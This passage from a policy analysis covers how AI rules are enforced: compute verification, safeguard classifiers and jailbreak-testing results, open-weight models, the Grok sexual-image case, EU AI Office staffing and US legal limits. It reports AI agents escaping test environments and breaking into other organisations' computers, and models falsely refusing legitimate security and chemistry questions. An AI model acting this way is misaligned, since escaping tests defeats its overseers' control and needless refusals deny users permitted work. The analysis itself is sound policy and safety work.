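Foreign regulators would find it very hard to verify a hostile state's training compute. The state can keep chips in military data centres that foreign inspectors may not enter, buy smuggled chips that appear in no sales record, and punish informants. It could also train a model at one site instead of spreading the work across thousands of small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in under ten months.

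States have sometimes accepted intrusive checks on their most sensitive weapons. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 short-notice inspections of nuclear facilities a year from 2011 to 2022, according to Rahman. An AI treaty could include similar visits, and chips designed to show signs of tampering would help inspectors. A state with specialised laboratories could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical. It could do more damage by corrupting the design or the factory, so that every chip gave false readings from the start.

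New chips are easier to control than existing ones because so few companies can make them. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site, or stop production if they lost track. This would limit how much a state could add to its hidden stock, but inspectors would still have to find the chips it hid before the agreement began. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. With today's methods, a government could probably detect a rival's largest data centres, but it could not confidently rule out a secret run of 10^25 or even 10^26 operations.

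## Do restrictions on content and advice work in practice?

A regulator can test whether a public chatbot follows a rule on answers by opening an account and asking it questions, which is easier than searching for hidden data centres. But a few test answers are weak evidence about the millions that a service gives in private. Regulators therefore depend on developers to apply such rules, and often learn of failures from users, researchers or journalists.

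### How a developer applies a rule

Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of requests it should decline and of sensitive ones it should answer. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but the model will sometimes misjudge a request. Large developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that score requests and answers for signs of forbidden material. If the score passes a set limit, the service refuses the request or stops the answer partway through.

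*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that needs very little compute monitors every conversation, using the numbers that the model computes as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a language model that needs more compute and evaluates the answer together with the question. The service refuses if their combined score is too high. Total compute stays low because most conversations never reach the second classifier.

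A service can also pass a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The Indian Express reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answers some of the computer security and biology questions sent to Anthropic's Fable 5. This still helps people whose questions are harmless, and it limits any help with harmful requests to what the weaker model can offer.

Account checks use information that doesn't appear in the conversation. A request to probe a server for weaknesses can be routine work for a security firm hired by the server's owner, or preparation for a crime by somebody else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that seem risky. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It also reviews past use to find and stop abusers. These measures require the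 developer to know something about its customers and keep records of what they ask, which many people would rather it didn't do.

### False refusals and missed violations

A safeguard can err by blocking something the rule allows (a false refusal) or by letting through something the rule forbids (a missed violation). With any given classifier, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because the developer can only raise or lower the threshold for blocking.

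Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are attempts to get help with a weapon. With a low threshold, the classifier might catch 99 of them but also block 1% of the harmless conversations, or about 10,000. If the developer raises the threshold until the classifier blocks only 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 1,000, it might catch only 90 of the attempts. It would still block about 11 harmless conversations for every attempt it catches. This ratio gets worse as violations become rarer, so a filter for weapons needs a far lower rate of false refusals than a filter for something common.

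A better classifier or a better-trained model can reduce both errors. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4 responded harmfully to 2.73% of harmful test requests and its successor, Opus 4.1, to 1.24%. False refusals rose from 0.05% to 0.08%, which is within the margin of error. The next improvement seems to have increased false refusals more. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Opus 4.5 responded harmfully to 0.22% of harmful requests but wrongly refused 0.23% of harmless ones, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The false refusals were mostly on chemical weapons, computer security and human trafficking, which students, security professionals and charity workers also ask about.

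These differences are small, and results vary between rounds of testing. Opus 4.1's false refusal rate, for example, was 0.08% in one round and 0.13% in another. The requests were also plain ones, and someone who really wants forbidden help will try harder than that.

### What happens when people try to get through

Safeguards have been bypassed many times, so the useful measure is how much effort a bypass takes. Cunningham and colleagues had testers look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a bypass as serious if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

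| Anthropic's classifier system | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Real queries refused | Computing cost, compared with the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Internal detector first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

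Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, and none found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. The system clearly costs less than the previous generation, but it is less certain that it is more secure. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found three or four serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts. But even at that rate, if the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic's own staff also designed the tests. Expert testers outside the main programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find strategies that worked broadly against the third system in the table.

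The newest system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%. A service handling 100 million queries a day could still wrongly refuse up to 50,000 of them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first published version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. If the previous generation in the table still cost about that much, the newest system would add less than 1%. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a large developer to leave out a weapons filter, at least if it can build one this efficient.

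OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its rules on hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that tests of this kind use prompts written to defeat earlier models. OpenAI runs them on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public service, so the results don't show how often ordinary users get forbidden help.

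But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also runs a stricter test in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no dangerous help in a set number of attempts. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test.

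The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests several companies' models, so its results depend less on any one developer's choices. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says its staff found a way around the safeguards in every system they tested, across a range of harmful requests. But the work was getting harder, and for biological misuse, getting around the safeguards took 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time had grown from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, and that protection varied widely between companies.

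Safeguards that take an expert several hours to bypass would probably deter a curious teenager, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. They therefore help more when a rule aims to make harm rarer than when even a single failure would be unacceptable.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards run on the developer's computers. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't screen the conversation with a classifier, route it to a stronger or weaker model, or close the user's account. The developer also can't see what people ask or correct mistakes in copies they have already downloaded. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, which the user can remove with further training.

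Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive retraining, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that an attacker has nothing to unlock. This is more promising for specialised knowledge, such as laboratory methods for pathogens, than for hacking, which relies mostly on ordinary programming skill. It would do little against fake sexual images, because a model needs only general knowledge of bodies and faces to make them. A user can also supply the missing material by training the model on it or including it in a request. It is unclear whether any safeguard can yet withstand a determined effort to remove it from a strong open-weight model.

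A law can still regulate companies that run open-weight models for other people. The largest of these models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most users rent access from a hosting company, which can install classifiers and check accounts as the original developer would. Regulating hosts won't help with small image models that run on a single graphics card, or with an attacker who can afford to rent bare hardware and run a large model on it.

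Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, the gap AISI estimated, a perfect safeguard on a closed model would delay an attacker by about that long. This temporary delay is useful if software companies spend it fixing flaws.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Grok posted many of the results in public, so outsiders could count them. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a study in which the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and Google's Gemini model classified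 2% as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Not all of these images were illegal, and software can misjudge a person's age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, acted quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) reports that before the end of the month, X had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

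The legal process has been much slower. On 14 October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation was still undecided on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. The quickest of these regulators was Canada's privacy commissioner, who concluded in June that X and the company behind Grok had broken privacy law (Sun, 2026, *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)*).

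The early restrictions were also incomplete. Brazilian authorities decided in February that X's corrections were insufficient. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. A company's announcement that it has fixed a problem is therefore weak evidence unless someone outside the company tests the fix.

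Ofcom also lacked the power to investigate images that people made in the separate Grok app. The UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can't interact with each other, it doesn't search several websites and it can't generate pornography. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, still blocked the app from making images of real people in revealing clothes after Ofcom contacted it. The law didn't clearly require this, and the company apparently acted because of public pressure and the threat of wider action.

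Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed its new ban on systems that make such images. The EU's Digital Services Act already obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, but X didn't mention Grok in its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Her argument is strong for X, which could have prevented much of the harm by taking its existing duties seriously. It is weaker for small undressing apps outside the large platforms, which the new ban covers but those duties don't.

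Some of these smaller services have yielded to pressure. Sun reports that three "nudifying" services withdrew from Australia in June 2026, after others had already left. By January, Ofcom had fined one such site, but for failing to check users' ages rather than for the images. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

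### Therapy and unlicensed practice

There is much less evidence about restrictions on professional advice. Nevada and Illinois have restricted AI therapy since the summer of 2025, but it is unclear whether either state has fined anyone under these laws. It is also unclear whether any court has held a chatbot's operator liable for practising medicine or law without a licence.

A lack of penalties wouldn't show that companies are complying. Fake nudes often circulate where victims and researchers can find them, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's advice, and the user may be grateful for it, not know that it was wrong, or not know that a law forbids it. A licensing board that relied on complaints would hear mostly about cases that ended badly.

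Officials could instead pose as patients. This would work well for California's rule on medical titles, but in Illinois the company could reasonably dispute whether a sympathetic conversation had become therapy.

Privacy regulators have been more active here too. Sun reports that Italy fined Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, in July 2026 for failing to protect children's privacy. The fine may make the company more careful with children, but it doesn't determine what a chatbot may tell them. Courts can also overturn such fines. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million under data-protection law in December 2024, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026 because of a dispute over jurisdiction.

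Some developers already try to prevent the kinds of harm that the therapy laws address. OpenAI tests its models on long conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may be suicidal or violent, but the whole exchange does. It also trains Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI says Astra improved on these tests, but the company chose unusually difficult cases, so the results don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

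### Registration and removal in China

China tries to detect problems before the public can use a service. By early 2025 the authorities had registered several hundred services under its filing rules, but that number doesn't measure how the models behaved afterwards.

The pass marks from 2024 are also fairly lenient. The 5% error rates they allow are more than 20 times what Anthropic measured for Opus 4.5, although the questions were different. Whatever the pass mark, a test with 1,000 questions can't rule out rare failures. A model that gave no bad answers could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 bad answers in every million.

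After products launch, the Chinese authorities rely on removing illegal ones. Sun reports that China's internet regulator announced in July 2026 that it had removed 14,000 illegal AI-generated products. It is unclear who found them, how long they had been available, how many were unregistered chatbots, or whether anyone paid a fine. Britain's enforcement is on a much smaller scale, with Ofcom issuing six fines in roughly its first year of enforcing the Online Safety Act. Ofcom lets each company respond to a provisional finding before it makes a final decision.

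China has moved quickly, but its rules also cover political content, so a model that passes may refuse to discuss subjects that people elsewhere can discuss freely. Error rates don't measure this loss, and counts of removed content don't separate fake nudes from jokes about officials.

### Material that is easy to recognise, and material that isn't

Restrictions on sexual images of children are the easiest to enforce. Consent is irrelevant, and a service loses very little by refusing a sexual image of an adult who looks young. It can therefore set a low threshold for blocking images and accept many false refusals.

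Sexual images of adults are harder to judge, because their legality depends on consent. SpaceXAI avoided having to determine consent by blocking all images of real people in revealing clothes. This also stops people from editing their own beach photographs, but most people would consider that a small loss. A company can often make a rule easier to apply by replacing a test that depends on context with a broader one that doesn't.

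The same solution hinders legitimate security work, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both attacking and repairing it. Anthropic said it had set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, and that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken triggers. That may be far more often than Anthropic's weapons classifier refuses queries, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many queries. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic has since relaxed its rules somewhat, and Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

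A broad rule would probably work worst for medical advice, because it would block urgent warnings along with bad advice. A narrower rule against dangerous advice would need a classifier that could determine the right dose for a particular patient, and a regulator would need doctors to check the classifier's decisions.

### Whether a few large services are enough

Enforcing restrictions against a few large services can prevent much of the harm when that harm comes from easy access. Grok let any X user undress a photo of a classmate or colleague with one sentence and publish the result where the victim's friends would see it. Many people who would do that on an app they already use won't go looking for a specialised site. Those who do can probably still find one, since a service that leaves Australia may continue elsewhere. Even so, reducing the number of images would be a success for this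 kind of law.

With weapons and serious cyberattacks, reducing the number of attempts is less reassuring, because the few people who persist matter most. Rules for the large closed services still cover the most capable models, and they force an attacker to spend time, use a weaker model or risk being noticed. That makes the rules worth having, but they will keep getting less effective unless open-weight models stop catching up with closed ones.

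Laws on professional advice can direct enforcement at the wrong services. Most people who ask an AI about their health or their troubles probably use a large company's general chatbot, but officials enforcing Nevada's ban would pursue small specialised apps and mostly leave the largest services alone. California's rule on medical titles applies to both. If a handful of large developers stopped their chatbots from posing as doctors, that would change most of the conversations the rule is meant to protect.

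## Staff, costs and legal powers

Officials who enforce a compute threshold have fairly few models to handle, because each one cost millions of dollars to train. The number is growing, though, and few governments have hired many people for this work. Rules on content and advice cover far more decisions, but companies make nearly all of them through their safeguards.

### The number of cases

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed the main compute thresholds by the end of 2028. When they wrote, in April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

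| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

The forecast starts from the total computation that developers will use for AI, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two earlier growth rates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they admit that the weights are subjective. They assume that 40% of the total will go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

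Kumar and Manning then divide this training compute between large and small models in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. The result depends heavily on the largest run's share, because a developer that uses half of all training compute on one model leaves much less for other models. They let that share vary between 5% and 50%, and ran the calculation 1,000 times to get their intervals.

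When they applied the method to 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within the 90% interval. But they had chosen the method's settings using data from those same years, so this is weaker support than it seems. A better test is Epoch AI's later count, which was 24 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024 and 33 by about mid-2025. At that pace there would have been about 42 by the end of 2025, slightly below the median forecast. The count of 33 is more than a year old, though, so it is little help in judging the forecasts for 2026 and later.

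The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number a law covers. The EU doesn't regulate models that developers offer only outside the EU, and some image and video models above the threshold may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify a large model can also acquire legal duties, and the forecast doesn't count these companies.

If the medians are right, about 48 new models will cross the European threshold in 2028, nearly one a week. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 15 models each year, so an authority could plan its staffing much more easily.

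As an illustration, suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users who each have one conversation a week, and its safeguards make the wrong decision in 0.1% of conversations. That would be 1.2 million wrong decisions a week, including both false refusals and missed violations. If officials spent two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would require a thousand full-time staff, in addition to the work of finding the errors.

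The developer's safeguards decide each case, and officials can audit those decisions by checking a random sample of conversations. To measure an error rate of about 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, they would need to read about 96,000 conversations. At two minutes each, that is 3,200 hours, or about two years of work for one inspector.

The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of users, so the workload depends mostly on how many services and kinds of violation the authority wants to audit. A doctor would need more than two minutes to check a medical answer, though. Reading real conversations also invades users' privacy. Inspectors could write their own test conversations instead, but these would show less about what users encounter. Inspectors could also examine the company's system as a whole, including how it sets its filters and handles complaints.

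### Who does the work

The unit of the European Commission's AI Office that supervises the most advanced models had 36 people just before the office gained its enforcement powers, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By late September it had about 40, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the whole AI Office has about 145 staff.

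AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 more people. If they had all joined the safety unit, it would have roughly doubled by September. They may have joined other units or not yet started, or the figure may describe the existing team.

With 40 people and 48 new models a year, the unit would have about ten months of one official's time per model. That might be enough to review documents, but a serious evaluation of a frontier model takes several specialists, and the unit also has to follow up incidents and supervise older models. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030.

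Hiring staff may be hard, because the EU's fixed pay scales can't match AI companies' salaries. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. It can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, which adds expertise but few full-time staff.

The New York Times found that limits on staff and budgets had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It is unclear how much the Commission spends on supervising frontier models.

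In the United States, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no power to fine AI companies. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Its current staff and budget are unclear. The NSA, not CAISI, makes the final decisions in the voluntary screening under the June 2026 executive order.

Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests getting more expertise from existing research centres instead of building a new agency. The centres she would use as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already work for the Department of Defense and have secure buildings and technical staff. They also don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Adding another assessor would still take time and money, but she thinks this is manageable.

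California relies on existing offices to carry out SB 53. Developers report safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike the Commission, neither office can demand a model and test it. It is unclear how much staff or money the state has assigned to this work, but receiving reports takes far fewer specialists than evaluating models.

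### What the AI Office has done so far

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical talks with companies as its first choice, with formal powers reserved for when talks are not enough.

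The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he may have seen the requests.

The office sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models, asking about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. The duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models of any size, whether or not they reach the compute threshold for systemic risk. This small office therefore has to divide its attention between a few very capable models and a much larger number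 of ordinary ones.

After the companies answered, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

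*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as the New York Times pointed out. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have little power over one of the most alarming things a frontier model has done so far, even though the model's training compute is well above the threshold.

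Virkkunen said in November that formal investigations were possible. Press coverage up to early December mentions no formal investigations or fines under the rules for general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the powers, said the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

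None of these requests seems to have tested whether a company counted its training compute correctly. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the signatories complain that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the EU's ban on systems that make sexual images without consent. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms. National authorities handle the rest, including most small undressing apps, so enforcement against those apps will depend on how well each member state funds its authority.

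Fines under the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Victims can complain to an authority or go to court themselves. On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. The Act lets the Commission put pressure on a few app stores instead of pursuing each app's maker.

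The Digital Services Act also suggests how slow such cases can be. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission has supervised large platforms under the law since 2023 and has made preliminary findings of a violation in 20 cases, but has fined only three companies. The Commission says its decisions have to hold up in court and that it mainly wants companies to improve. It recently closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised changes, so the number of fines understates the law's effect.

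European regulators also have to consider the US government's reaction. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Nearly all the developers of the most advanced closed models are American, so a fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response.

### What compliance costs

The best-known official cost estimates are for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and education. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, and a business using the system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

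A supporting study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, gave much higher figures for a company with no quality management system, which would have to spend an estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large manufacturer probably has such a system already and a start-up probably doesn't, so the same rule can cost the start-up far more.

The Commission had an interest in presenting its proposal as affordable, and it made these estimates before chatbots became popular. The estimates also don't cover the duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, because legislators added those later.

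If a developer hired ten people to comply with a threshold law, at $400,000 each including overheads, it would spend $4 million a year. That is about 6% of the $70 million in chip time that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations, but 57% of the $7 million they estimated for 10^25. These percentages overstate the burden somewhat, because developers also spend a lot on staff and experiments. Still, the burden would be much greater for a company just above the European threshold than for the largest developers. California's rules, which require less and start at 10^26, would probably be much less of a burden.

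The cost of complying with restrictions on answers depends on what a company already has. A large developer with efficient classifiers can add a weapons filter very cheaply. A small company has to build or buy one. It may also need lawyers to tell it which answers count as therapy in each state, and that expense doesn't fall as computers get cheaper.

### Legal limits on compute reporting

In the United States, a federal agency needs a statute that lets it demand reports on training runs. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Critics doubted that the act covered routine reporting by AI companies, and President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question. An agency that read an old law this broadly today would take a bigger risk, because the Supreme Court told judges in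 *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. The EU and some American states avoided this problem by putting their thresholds or reporting duties in new legislation.

Training compute can be a trade secret because it helps rivals estimate what a model cost and, combined with the parameter count, how much data the developer used. Reporting the figure confidentially to a regulator does much less damage than publishing it, if the regulator keeps its files secure. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

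The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so duties to publish can be challenged under it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to express opinions on controversial questions. A duty to report the number of operations used in training should be fairly safe, because that number is a plain fact. A published assessment of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion and more open to challenge.

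The AI company xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company raised claims about trade secrets and compelled speech. It is unclear whether a court has issued a final decision.

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the Commission can threaten to remove the model from that market. This threat should work well against a company that sells access to European customers, but it works poorly against a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no European office or revenue.

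### Free speech and the output of AI

When a law restricts speech because of its content, American courts usually require the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. This test, called strict scrutiny, may apply to restrictions on content and advice. Compute thresholds mostly avoid it because they don't depend on a model's output.

California's laws on election deepfakes did badly in court. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with an AI imitation of her voice, challenged two of them. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, which banned materially deceptive images and recordings of candidates around elections, and in August 2025 he struck it down. He accepted the state's interest in fair elections but found that the law covered too much protected speech, including satire, and that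 people could answer false videos with their own speech.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block such material. The judge struck it down because of Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It is much less clear that Section 230 protects a company whose own AI system generates the material, because the company may have helped create it.

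Laws against fake sexual images have a better chance in court. The highest courts of Illinois and Minnesota upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, in *People v. Austin* (2019) and *State v. Casillas* (2020), mainly because sharing them seriously invades the victim's privacy. The privacy argument applies less directly to a fake image, which reveals nothing true about the victim's body. But a fake can cause much the same humiliation, and a ban limited to realistic images of identifiable people who haven't consented would restrict little political satire.

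Entirely synthetic sexual images of children are harder to ban in the United States than in Europe. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography, reasoning that making it harmed no real child. States can still ban such images if they are legally obscene, and the Court didn't rule on pictures that alter photographs of real children. The European ban covers all synthetic material of this kind, so an American copy of it might be partly unconstitutional.

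Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge wasn't prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, because the company hadn't explained why words produced by a language model should qualify. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it.

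Users' right to receive answers could matter more for bans on advice than whether a machine can speak. If a woman asked about her stomach pain, the state would have to justify keeping the answer from her. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court also refused to give professional speech weaker protection as a general category, although states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech.

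Illinois could argue that its law regulates the practice of therapy, not speech, but a challenger would reply that a chatbot's therapy consists entirely of words. California's rule against posing as a licensed professional is easier to defend, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. A government defending rules on help with weapons would have to show why a particular answer is dangerous, which is easier for detailed instructions than for textbook chemistry.

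### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't override any state law by itself, because only the Constitution, a valid federal statute, or a regulation based on one can do that.

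The most detailed recent proposals would affect compute thresholds much more than restrictions on use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would stop states from responding to new harms.

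If Congress passes the November revision of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, with its exception for more protective state laws, California could keep a stricter threshold or demand more from developers above it. Companies that hoped for one national rule would benefit less, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

The boundary between development and use is less clear than the June draft implied. A law that forbids chatbots to pose as doctors regulates their use, but a developer may comply by training the model differently. A law that required refusal training would regulate development, even if its only purpose was to prevent forbidden answers. Trahan's office said the draft would also override part of a California law on marking AI-generated content, which most people would consider a rule about output. Courts would probably have to settle many such cases one at a time,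 and until they did, companies would not know which state rules they had to obey.
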